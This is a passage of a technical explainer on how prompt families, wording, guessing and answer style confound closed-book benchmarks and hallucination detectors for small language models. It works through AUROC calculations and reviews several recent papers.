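# Telling factual knowledge from prompt style in closed-book benchmarks of small language models

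## Closed-book accuracy, detectors and the prompt families that link them

A closed-book benchmark is a set of factual questions that a language model must answer from what it learned in training, without any documents to consult. The model's score is the share of questions it gets right, which researchers read as a rough measure of what it knows. The answers, each labelled right or wrong, can also be used to build and test a detector, which is any method that scores how likely a model's answer is to be true. A working detector would let a developer flag false answers before anyone relied on them.

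A model's right answers are not spread evenly across a benchmark. It may do well on capital cities and badly on the founding years of museums, and the wording of a question reveals which kind it is. A detector can therefore score well by recognising the type of question, without any information about whether a particular answer is true. A feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being the property under test is called a shortcut. On ordinary questions, shortcuts generally do the most damage with small language models (here, models of up to about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training), as one would expect given that small models make many mistakes and the mistakes cluster by question type. This pattern does not hold for very obscure questions.

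### From a question to a label

Many closed-book questions begin as database entries that pair, for example, a book with its author or a person with their spouse. A prompt template, which is fixed wording with a blank for the part that changes, turns each entry into a question. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) lists templates from EntityQuestions, a dataset covering 24 such relations, including "Who is the author of ___?" and "Who is ___ married to?" Questions that share a template, type or source form a prompt family. Grouping by type or source matters for benchmarks with handwritten questions. A family's base rate for a model is the share of its questions that the model answers correctly. Base rates can differ for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. For example, a model can guess a profession more easily than a personal name because there are far fewer professions.

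In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave each model only the question and a fixed instruction to reason briefly and then answer directly, or reply "I don't know". A program then compared the final answer with a reference answer and its aliases, and counted a match if either string contained the other. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the program instead measured word overlap with lists of correct and incorrect answers. It marked a response right only if its best overlap with a correct answer was strictly higher than its best overlap with an incorrect one, so the label depends partly on how the answer is phrased.

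In two of three comparisons, the choice of grading rule changed accuracy only slightly. Fan and colleagues regraded the answers of Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, to 35,821 questions from three datasets, this time giving no credit for answers that were only a fragment of the reference. This removed 457 matches and lowered mean accuracy from 37.68% to 36.20%. On a sample of 300 questions, accuracy was 44% when a language model judged answers by meaning and 42% with string matching. On 100 TruthfulQA questions, the treatment of evasive answers made a ten-point difference, since the same judge rated 44% of answers truthful but only 34% both truthful and informative.

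The bigger decision is how to score refusals. Fan and colleagues count "I don't know" as an error. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses GPT-4o-mini to label each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and then excludes the abstentions. Both choices are defensible, but they can give the same model quite different base rates, as an example below shows.

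### Kinds of detector

The detectors that need the least computation use token probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, and a lower value means the model was more confident. An answer whose three tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a perplexity of about 1.60, compared with 1.11 if all three had probability 0.9. The weakness of perplexity is that it can also be high when the model is confident of the fact but unsure how to phrase it. A variant asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the reply "False" as the warning signal.

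Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with randomness in the sampling, and measure how much the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT, one of the detectors that Li and colleagues include, checks whether the extra samples support or contradict the main answer. Semantic entropy groups samples that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups, which is zero when every sample agrees and grows as they disagree. In a simplified version that only counts samples, seven answers of "Paris" and three of "Lyon" give −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. Grouping by meaning removes much of the noise from phrasing, but it doesn't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, and each verdict takes several generations instead of one.

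Probes work on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. Researchers fit the weights on answers with known labels. A probe can most easily learn the shortcut at this step, because a hidden state holds information about the question as well as the answer, and the fitting procedure does not favour weights that track truth over weights that track the question's family. Li and colleagues found that access to internal signals raises the best performance a detector can reach but does not guarantee robust gains. Detectors that need no labels can also be misled. If a family has only a handful of plausible answers, the model's token probabilities and its agreement with itself may both be high whether or not it knows the answers. Researchers therefore take two standard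 precautions. They compare the detector with a text-only baseline, a classifier that sees the text but none of the model's internals, and they use a disjoint split, in which training and test data have no overlap in whichever unit the researchers specify (facts, entities, templates or families).

### What AUROC measures

The usual metric for detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

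Suppose a detector gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. There are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher score in five of them; the exception is 0.4 against 0.6. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a win. (Li and colleagues score the risk of hallucination instead, so their wrong answers should come out on top, but reversing both the scores and the labels leaves the number unchanged.)

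AUROC has the advantage that it does not depend on any cut-off between "probably true" and "probably false". It also pools all pairs of right and wrong answers and counts them equally, whether the two answers are to the same kind of question or to quite different kinds.

### What the family alone is worth

Take a model that answers 80% of the questions in family A correctly and 20% of those in family B, with 100 questions in each. That makes 80 right and 20 wrong answers in A, and 20 right and 80 wrong in B, so 100 right and 100 wrong in all. Now take a detector whose only input is the family. It gives every answer in A a score of 1 and every answer in B a score of 0. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer:

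| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Number of pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | 1 | 6,400 |
| A | A | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | ½ (tie) | 800 |
| B | B | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | ½ (tie) | 800 |
| B | A | 20 × 20 = 400 | 0 | 0 |

The credit adds up to 8,000 out of 10,000, an AUROC of 0.80. The detector is also 80% accurate as a classifier, since calling every answer in A right and every answer in B wrong gives 80 + 80 = 160 correct verdicts out of 200. Within each family, however, every answer has the same score, so every pair is a tie, the AUROC is 0.50, and the detector cannot tell a true answer from a false one.

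With base rates of 60% and 40%, the effect shrinks. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 winning pairs. A has 60 × 40 = 2,400 ties and B has 40 × 60 = 2,400, and each tie counts as half a win, so together they add 2,400. The remaining 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs are losses. The total is 6,000 out of 10,000, so AUROC is 0.60, and accuracy also falls to 60%.

A shorter formula works for families of any size. If *a* is the share of all right answers that come from family A, and *b* is the share of all wrong answers that come from A, then the family-only AUROC is ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2. In the first example, that is ½ + (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.80.

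Real gaps can be nearly this wide. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) reports a closed-book test with 450 questions about indications (what a drug is for) and 406 about contraindications (when not to give it). Granite-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, got 58.7% of the indication questions right and 12.8% of the contraindication questions. That is 264 right and 186 wrong answers in the indication family, and 52 right and 354 wrong in the contraindication family. So *a* is 264/316, *b* is 186/540, and the family-only AUROC is about 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.62 for OLMo-2-7B. The shortcut is weakest for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of the four models, with an AUROC of 0.55, because that model did poorly on both kinds of question (36.0% and 28.1%).

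### Are small models really worse?

That last result is awkward for the simple story. Fan and colleagues' figures for unmodified models give a wider view (accuracy in %):

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.84 | 36.65 | 18.54 | 2.24 | 36.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.32 | 24.82 | 17.73 | 2.96 | 45.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.67 | 44.93 | 31.97 | 5.69 | 46.27 |
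| Qwen3-8B | 63.75 | 30.94 | 21.45 | 3.01 | 42.72 |

All five columns are closed-book question answering, so a researcher might well pool them to get a larger test set. The name of the dataset would then strongly predict the label. On an equal mix of TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a detector that recognises only the source reaches an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.86 for the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Within this range of sizes, the problem is therefore not worse for the smaller model.

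Comparing small models with very large ones needs a common scale of difficulty. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a single-author preprint, built one from 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. A ladder of six reference models fixes the tiers: a question belongs to tier 2, for example, if Qwen2.5-7B answers it correctly and Qwen2.5-0.5B does not. It is no surprise, then, that accuracy falls from tier to tier. The informative part is where each model falls (accuracy in %, with half credit for some partly correct answers):

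| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87 | 60 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 88 | 31 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98 | 79 | 26 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 98 | 95 | 68 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 67 | 20 |

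The small models' accuracy drops steeply between tiers 2 and 4, while that of GPT-5.5, a far larger commercial model, stays high until tier 6. On a benchmark made of tiers 2 and 3 in equal parts, always predicting "right" for Llama-3.2-3B is correct 59.5% of the time, and a detector that knows the tier is correct 78.5% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the constant prediction is already correct 99.5% of the time, and knowing the tier adds nothing. The AUROC values are nevertheless similar, at about 0.80 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.75 for GPT-5.5, because nearly all of GPT-5.5's few errors are in tier 3. The GPT-5.5 value means very little because it rests on so few errors.

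The comparison reverses on obscure questions. GPT-5.5 answers 95% of tier 5 and 20% of tier 7 correctly, which gives a family-only AUROC of 0.88, while Llama-3.2-3B has almost no right answers to detect. The shortcut therefore appears whenever a benchmark mixes questions a model mostly knows with questions it mostly doesn't. Small models make the problem worse in the sense that the questions benchmark builders ordinarily use already include both kinds for them, with plenty of errors for a detector to learn from.

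Tier 4 also shows how the treatment of refusals can change a model's base rate. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B both score 7% there if refusals count as errors. By Li's count, though, Llama-3.2-3B answers 22% of the questions wrongly and declines nearly all the rest, while Gemma-3-4B answers 91% wrongly. If a researcher drops refusals, Gemma-3-4B stays at 7% and Llama-3.2-3B rises to about 24%.

Obscurity also affects accuracy outside such constructed tiers. *NanoKnow* (2026) studies nanochat, a small model whose training text can be inspected, and reports that its closed-book accuracy is more than twice as high on questions whose answers are frequent in that text as on questions whose answers are rare. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences from Llama-3.1-8B by hand and found 24% correct when the subject and object never occurred near each other in a Wikipedia snapshot, and 81% correct when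 they did so at least 20 times. This co-occurrence count depends on the answer as well as the question, so it provides some evidence about whether the sentence is true. But it also partly reflects fame, which is easy to detect from the names in a prompt.

Question type affects accuracy separately from fame. In *REAP* (2026), an entry in a shared task on extracting facts from language models, the hardest relations without special prompting were those with long lists of answers, such as everyone who has won a given award, and those asking for an exact quantity, such as an area or a seating capacity. Some of that difficulty was unrelated to knowledge, because the models also had to produce valid JSON, a strict data format, in the same pass. With prompts written for each relation and a separate reasoning stage, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9B scored 0.51 on the validation set (macro-F1, which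 penalises both missing and superfluous answers), compared with 0.65 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

### OnionEval and the gap between benchmarks

*OnionEval* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) investigates why small models' results differ sharply from one benchmark to another. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark for recognising false statements, small models did nearly as well as large ones, but on its "General" part they did much worse. Sun and colleagues built 3,356 questions about 515 common entities. They took simple facts, had GPT-4 write false versions, and asked models to judge statements with a yes or a no. Then they put the same statements in a story. For example, a book makes a false claim about tulips, a reader called Mike disagrees with it, and the model has to decide whether Mike is correct.

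Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.49% on the bare statements and 0.15% on the wrapped ones. Gemma-2-9B fell from 94.30% to 35.48%, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B fell only from 91.46% to 89.08%. Sun and colleagues conclude that small models hold the facts but reason badly about context. As evidence, they report that step-by-step prompting raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the wrapped statements to 69.45%.

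The conclusion is plausible, but both scores in the comparison are weak measures of knowledge. Some of the false statements are absurd (in one, aliens invented the Segway), so a model can reject them without knowing who invented it. Ignorance alone would not explain a score of 0.15%, because random guessing would get about half of a balanced set of yes/no questions right. A score that low suggests a systematic habit, such as always giving the same reply, or replies in the wrong format, which Sun and colleagues count as errors. Their wrapped prompt tells the model to think step by step but also to reply with only "yes" or "no", within 32 tokens. The size of the drop is also uncertain, at least for Llama-3.2-3B, because the results table gives its wrapped score as 0.9% while the text gives a baseline of 23.92%.

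The cause of the drop hardly matters for training a detector. On a pool with equal numbers of bare and wrapped versions of the Llama-3.1-8B answers, a detector that uses only whether Mike is in the prompt reaches an AUROC of 0.99.

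## Closed-book scores that change with the wording or come from guesses

OnionEval's story about Mike changes a question drastically, but replacing even a single word can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers have to choose a wording before they can label answers to train a detector. If one wording produces more right answers than another, those labels carry information about the wording. A right answer can also be a lucky or well-informed guess, and the label "correct" doesn't separate such guesses from facts the model has stored.

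### The same fact in many wordings

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, took 12,500 facts from the database Wikidata, 500 for each of 25 relations, and wrote one question template per relation. Software produced up to 29 variants of each question by substituting synonyms, translating the question into another language and back, or deleting function words. Seven models, the largest with 11 billion parameters, answered the questions. The final answer was the one with the highest total probability across all versions.

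One question was where the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer is buried. The original wording produced the right answer, Heidelberg, but replacing "buried" with "inhumed" changed the answer to Erlangen. The 30 versions produced 18 different answers, including "Erlangen, Germany" seven times and "Heidelberg" four times, so pooling them turned a right answer into a wrong one. Overall, pooling raised accuracy for three of the seven models and lowered it for the other four.

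Some of this instability comes from the experiment rather than the models. Translating the Gadamer question into Japanese and back produced one that began "Where are the goodly places?", which no model should be expected to answer with "Heidelberg". When Kamoda and colleagues used better paraphrases from GPT-3 and dropped one troublesome relation, pooling also helped a fourth model. Their scoring also required an exact match, so "Heidelberg, Germany" would have counted as wrong.

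Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Learning Facts in Language Models?*, controlled the quality of the wordings more carefully. They wrote five templates for each of 41 relations, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and asked human reviewers to remove poor results. The final dataset, MyriadLAMA, has 4,100 templates. Their evaluation method, BELIEF, repeatedly draws a random selection of wordings, computes the accuracy for each draw, and reports the average and the gap between the best and worst draws. The results for Llama3-8B, which had to fill in a missing word, depend heavily on what else is in the prompt:

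| Contents of the prompt | Mean accuracy | Gap between best and worst draw | Replies of one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 34.3% | 28.6 points | 15.7% |
| Plus four examples from random relations | 52.1% | 20.3 points | 81.5% |
| Plus four examples from the same relation | 68.7% | 12.4 points | 90.7% |
| Plus four examples in the same template | 72.7% | 2.2 points | 91.9% |

With the instruction alone, the choice of wording changes the score by almost 29 points, although the model and the facts stay the same. Suppose the best and worst draws are equally far from the average, at about 48.6% and 20.0%, and a researcher pools their answers. A detector that identifies only which draw a wording came from would reach an AUROC of 0.66 on that pool, even though each fact appears once in each half. With four examples in the same template, the same calculation gives 0.51.

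The draws also show that wording affects many questions at once. If Zhao and colleagues had picked a template independently for each of their 24,643 subject-relation pairs, the good and bad choices would have cancelled out, and the standard deviation between draws could not have exceeded about 0.3 points, but they report 3.5 points for the instruction-only prompt. Presumably each draw used the same template for every question about a relation, as most benchmarks do.

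The table suggests that this sensitivity largely reflects poor evaluation rather than what the model knows. Most of the gap disappears once the prompt shows the model what kind of answer to give, probably because the model often fails to work out the task from the instruction alone. Strict grading is not the main cause, because the grader accepts any reply that contains the right answer.

The 72.7% in the last row isn't a pure measure of knowledge either, because four examples from the same relation also reveal the type of answer, such as a country or a musical instrument, which makes guessing easier. A template can also suggest an answer without any subject. Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject with meaningless text such as "N/A" and gave the prompts to BERT, an older and much smaller family of models. The answer "science" had an average probability of 8.3% across the templates for "instance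 of", but 52.8% in the template "___ contains ___ as one of its elements". If "science" happens to be the right answer for some subject, a model can answer correctly with that template without ever having encountered the subject.

### The same questions inside a chat template

The wording of the question is only part of a prompt. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers train it further on instructions and human preferences to make an assistant, which expects a chat template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared prompt formats on 22,267 questions, of which 12,509 came from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA. They counted confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. (This is the same as a perplexity of at most about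 1.05.)

| Model | Base model, two solved examples | Assistant, chat template | Assistant, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Huang and colleagues' counts don't really support their conclusion that the change in the model's weights explains most of the increase in confident errors. For Llama-3-8B, the assistant makes 619 more confident errors than the base model, and 529 of these (85%) disappear with the chat template. The share is 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B. By this measure, the prompt format accounts for most of the increase in two of the three models.

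Even that division is rough, because each comparison changes more than one thing. The base model's prompt contains two solved examples and an instruction to reply with only the entity's name. The chat prompt keeps the instruction but omits the examples. The bare prompt has neither, although Huang and colleagues describe it as identical to the base model's prompt. A cleaner test would also give the bare question to the base model and the two examples to the assistant.

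Longer answers can also change which of two models appears to make more confident errors, because perplexity is sensitive to phrasing. One intermediate version of Mistral-7B replies in sentences of roughly 10 to 12 tokens and makes only 13 confident errors, while its base model replies in about three tokens and makes 186. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference in errors to words such as "the" and "official", which have plausible alternatives and so lower the average probability of a sentence. When they lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80, the wordier model made more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 to 1,341.

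Very few of the confident errors were grading mistakes. Two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed 493 as false; the other seven included "Khalil Gibran" for "Kahlil Gibran" and a few answers at the wrong level of geographical detail. This is good evidence that prompt formats can change how confidently a model states falsehoods.

The effect on accuracy is much less clear. In Huang and colleagues' main results, Mistral-7B falls from 52.3% as a base model to 41.6% as an assistant, but in their breakdown by dataset it rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. These figures cannot describe the same run, since a model that scores 28.5% and 45.1% on two datasets cannot score 52.3% on both together. The count of the assistant's confident errors also differs, from 1,366 in one place to 1,630 in another. Confident errors increase greatly in every version of the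 results, but the exact multiples may be unreliable.

Consistency is not a reliable sign of knowledge in the assistants, since 68.4% of their confident errors stayed the same under repeated sampling. Semantic entropy, a detector that measures disagreement between sampled answers, had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but 0.51 on assistants.

Even among confident answers, the dataset a question comes from helps predict whether the answer is right. The Mistral-7B assistant gave 4,520 right and 1,180 wrong confident answers on PopQA, and 4,453 right and 450 wrong on TriviaQA. Knowing only the dataset gives an AUROC of 0.61 on that pool. Huang and colleagues tried detectors on a sample of this model's confident answers, and the best, the entropy of the final layer's predictions, scored 0.69. If the sample had roughly the same mix of datasets as the pool, a good part of that modest score could come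 from telling PopQA from TriviaQA.

### Astrid Lindgren and the Swedish-sounding name

Even with a well-chosen prompt and a careful grader, a model can score points by guessing. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* with the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A closed-book benchmark gives full marks to a model that continues with "Sweden", whether it has stored Lindgren's birthplace or has learned only that people with Swedish-sounding names are usually born in Sweden.

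Their method, PRISM, builds datasets that separate these cases for a particular model. It first sets aside generic language modelling, where the prompt doesn't ask for a fact. It then checks whether an answer is stable, meaning among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. An unstable answer of the right type, such as a random city for a birthplace, counts as guesswork. A stable answer can still rest on a surface cue, which Saynova and colleagues call heuristics recall. They look for three cues: words that the subject and the answer share, a personal name that suggests a nationality or language, and a template that favours one answer for any subject (such as London for "Adam Doe was born in"). To collect clear examples, they used invented people, about whom a model cannot have memorised anything.

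The remaining category is exact fact recall. An answer qualifies if it is correct, stable and free of the three cues, and if the model has probably memorised the fact. Saynova and colleagues use Wikipedia page views to estimate how likely memorisation is.

Saynova and colleagues also inspected 1,209 statements from CounterFact, a dataset that researchers often use to study how models recall facts. GPT-2 XL completes all of them correctly, and earlier work had treated them as facts the model knew. They found that the model probably relied on heuristics for 510 of the statements (42%) and that 365 (30%) were too obscure for it to have memorised. The two groups may overlap, so the percentages can't be added together, but a large part of this "known" set is doubtful.

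Experiments on the models' internals also give the distinction some support. Saynova and colleagues disrupted parts of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B to measure which parts mattered for each kind of answer. Middle layers were important for exact recall, while guesswork and heuristics depended more on late layers at the last token of the prompt.

PRISM is better at finding safe examples than at judging a particular answer. A question about Lindgren's birthplace would fail its test for exact recall because her name is a cue, even though she is so famous that many models have probably stored the answer. The sizes of the PRISM datasets are therefore not estimates of how often models guess.

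The datasets also contain many prompts for each fact. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL has 1,322 prompts for 191 facts, and the one for Llama 2 7B has 5,481 prompts for 580 facts. A random split of the prompts will put paraphrases of the same fact in both the training and test data, so a disjoint split has to keep all prompts for a fact on the same side.

### Invented people with informative surnames

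Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people so that they could control how well a surname predicts a person's attributes, which real names don't allow. Each person has a first name, a middle name and a surname, along with six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and the employer's city. They paired surnames with attribute values. With probability ρ (rho), a person receives the value paired with their surname, and otherwise a random one. The surname gives no information about the attribute at ρ = 0 and fully determines it at ρ = 1.

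Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities and a model has learned only which city goes with each surname. It is right with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/100, which is 1% at ρ = 0, 50.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 90.1% at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, its closed-book score would suggest excellent knowledge of thousands of individuals, even though it has learned nothing specific to any of them.

Wang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on descriptions of 10,000 of the people, using 50 text templates per person, and then on questions and answers about 5,000 of them. For the detection test, they took 2,000 people from the training text and created strangers by changing their middle names. They asked the models for each person's birthplace, and the detectors had to tell answers about the original people from answers about the strangers. They repeated the experiment with an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B,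 which they trained further on a mixture of the profiles and ordinary web text.

Some detectors did well when surnames revealed nothing. As ρ rose towards 0.9, the AUROC fell sharply for perplexity, two entropy measures, an attention score and a linear probe on the hidden states, both in the models trained from scratch and in SmolLM2-1.7B. This is because a model at ρ = 0 can be confident only about people it has memorised, which makes confidence a useful signal, whereas at ρ = 0.9 the surname alone justifies a confident answer about someone it has not memorised.

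The mathematical part of the paper makes the same point in a simplified setting. In one region of the input space, the label is +1 with probability 0.99; in a second region, it is −1 with probability 0.99; everywhere else, both labels are equally likely. The best prediction has a magnitude of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the two predictable regions and 0 elsewhere. Wang and colleagues prove, under technical assumptions, that a kernel method (regression based on similarity between inputs) that fits all its training data and still generalises well will approach this prediction. Its predictions for new points in the predictable regions will therefore have high confidence and pass any threshold below 0.98. Kernel methods approximate very wide neural networks, so for language models the theorem is more of an analogy than a proof, and the experiments are stronger evidence.

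This effect lowers the AUROC, whereas the family shortcut raises it. In the test with altered middle names, each stranger keeps a surname from the training text, so a detector gains nothing by recognising surnames. Both effects can occur at once. A correlation in the training text can make the model's errors look like knowledge, and a correlation in the benchmark can then hide the detector's failure to tell the two apart.

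The labels in this experiment record whether a person appeared in the training text, not whether the model's answer is true. At ρ = 0.9, a model may use the surname rule for both familiar people and strangers, in which case the detector fails partly because the model is doing the same thing for both groups. This is still a failure for a developer who wants to catch answers about strangers. A researcher who labels all answers about familiar people "known" would also be mislabelling the ones that come from the rule.

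Wang and colleagues repeated the test with question style in place of surnames. During training on questions and answers, they tied an attribute such as profession to one fixed question template with a given probability. Perplexity's AUROC was almost 1 without this correlation and collapsed as the correlation grew. Most other detectors also got worse. They also taught models to reply "I don't know" to questions about strangers, and tied the template to the attribute only in those questions. As the correlation grew, the models refused fewer questions about strangers and answered fewer questions about familiar people correctly.

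In the surname version of the refusal experiment, unnecessary refusals caused almost all the lost accuracy on familiar people, and the model gave very few false answers. A benchmark that counts refusals as errors would record these facts as unknown, even if the model would have answered correctly after different training.

The problem extends beyond invented people. Wang and colleagues tested two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the SimpleQA benchmark and grouped the questions by how often the entities in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Detectors of wrong answers did worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than guessing in the highest group. This is compatible with Fan and colleagues' finding that sentences about frequently co-occurring entities are more often true, because a strong association makes a right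 answer more likely but also makes the remaining errors harder to distinguish from right answers.

### Errors with and without an association behind them

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for associations in ordinary errors, rather than creating them on purpose as Wang and colleagues did. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often occurs near "Chicago", so a model may give Chicago as his birthplace. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination. If a model knows nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, the error is an unassociated hallucination.

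To separate the two, they stopped the model from passing information from the subject's name to later tokens. They measured how much this changed the probabilities of possible answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average change for right answers, they labelled the error associated; otherwise, they labelled it unassociated.

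Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers to 12,293 prompts made from Wikidata facts. Of its 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. The figures for Mistral-7B were similar. Cheang and colleagues then tested detectors on equal numbers of right answers and one type of error, with 1,000 of each for training and 200 of each for testing. The AUROC values, averaged over five random splits, were as follows:

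| Detector | Llama-3-8B, associated errors | Llama-3-8B, unassociated errors | Mistral-7B, associated errors | Mistral-7B, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
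| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and only weakly whether the result is true. The conclusion is well supported for this kind of prompt, because the gap between the two types of error is large and appears for every detector and both models. The probes keep a small advantage on associated errors, so the hidden states may also carry a little information about truth.

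The bottom row, popularity, casts the most doubt on the probes. Popularity is the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, so measuring it requires no access to the model. Yet it comes within 0.06 of the best probe for Llama-3-8B on unassociated errors, and for Mistral-7B it beats the probe on the subject's hidden state. Much of the probes' apparent success at detecting false answers could come from detecting obscure subjects.

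The question template may also contribute. When a model has little information about a subject, the hidden state at the last token consists largely of features common to all prompts with the same template. Cheang and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between these states at layer 25 of Llama-3-8B was about 0.5 for unassociated errors, compared with about 0.2 for right answers and associated errors. (A value of 1 means that two states point in the same direction.) A probe could use this similarity as a legitimate sign of missing knowledge. But if some relations produce far more unassociated errors than others, the probe could also learn to recognise those relations, and random splits can't rule that out.

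A pooled score hides these differences because it depends on the mix of errors. The probability of the answer needs no training, so its AUROC for Llama-3-8B on a mixture is the weighted average of its AUROCs for the two error types. For the same detector and model, that average is 0.80 with the natural mix, in which 16% of errors are associated, and about 0.68 with equal numbers of both types. Popular subjects shift the mix toward associated errors, which made up about 29% of errors in the most popular subject group, compared with about 1% in the least popular third of groups.

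Training a model to refuse has the same difficulty. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that type but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, they raised the refusal rate for that type to only 33%.

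### When does a right answer count as known?

Cheang and colleagues label right answers "factual association", which they define as knowledge that the model stores reliably. In practice, they give this label to any answer that matches the reference. They never apply the attention test to individual right answers. Since the test's threshold is the average for right answers, some of them must fall below it. By the standard they use for errors, these would be unassociated successes, or lucky guesses.

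Applying the test to right answers would help, but it would not show whether the model recalled the fact or guessed it from the name. Blocking information from the words "Astrid Lindgren" removes both the author's identity and the Swedish sound of her name, so a guess based on the name could produce the same large change as a stored fact. Asking the question in several wordings exposes answers like "Heidelberg" that depend on a particular phrasing, but it doesn't separate recall from guessing either, because the name appears in every wording.

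An invented person with the same surname makes a better comparison. If the model also answers "Sweden" for a made-up Lindgren with another Swedish first name, its answer about the author is weak evidence of recall, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the fact. If the answers differ, and the one about the real person is correct under several wordings, it is much safer to say that the model knows the fact.

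How strict the label needs to be depends on the claim. A developer who wants to flag false answers can count a lucky guess as correct, because the user gets a true answer either way. A researcher who claims that a probe reads stored knowledge has to exclude guesses, but strict filtering can introduce a confound. PRISM accepts only facts about subjects popular enough for the model to have memorised them, so comparing its exact-recall set with the model's ordinary errors would also compare famous subjects with obscure ones. The researcher would then have to match the two groups on popularity, relation and template, or the probe could learn to separate them by those features instead of by stored knowledge.

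## HaluEval and TruthfulQA: recognising answers by their style

The labels in the experiments so far mostly came from grading a model's own answers. Many researchers skip this step by using benchmarks that supply a true and a false answer to each question. This solves the base-rate problem, because each question appears equally often with both labels and so can't be used on its own to predict which answer is true. But the two answers may differ in style, meaning length, hedging, phrasing or any other feature apart from truth. A detector that learns this difference can do well on the benchmark and still fail on a model's own answers, where the same model wrote both the right and wrong ones.

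### Guessing the label from half the input

Researchers met this problem earlier in natural language inference, where a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone, which should not be enough to decide. The classifiers still labelled about 67% of examples correctly on SNLI, a standard dataset with three labels, where guessing gets about a third right. Poliak and colleagues found the same weakness across ten datasets that year.

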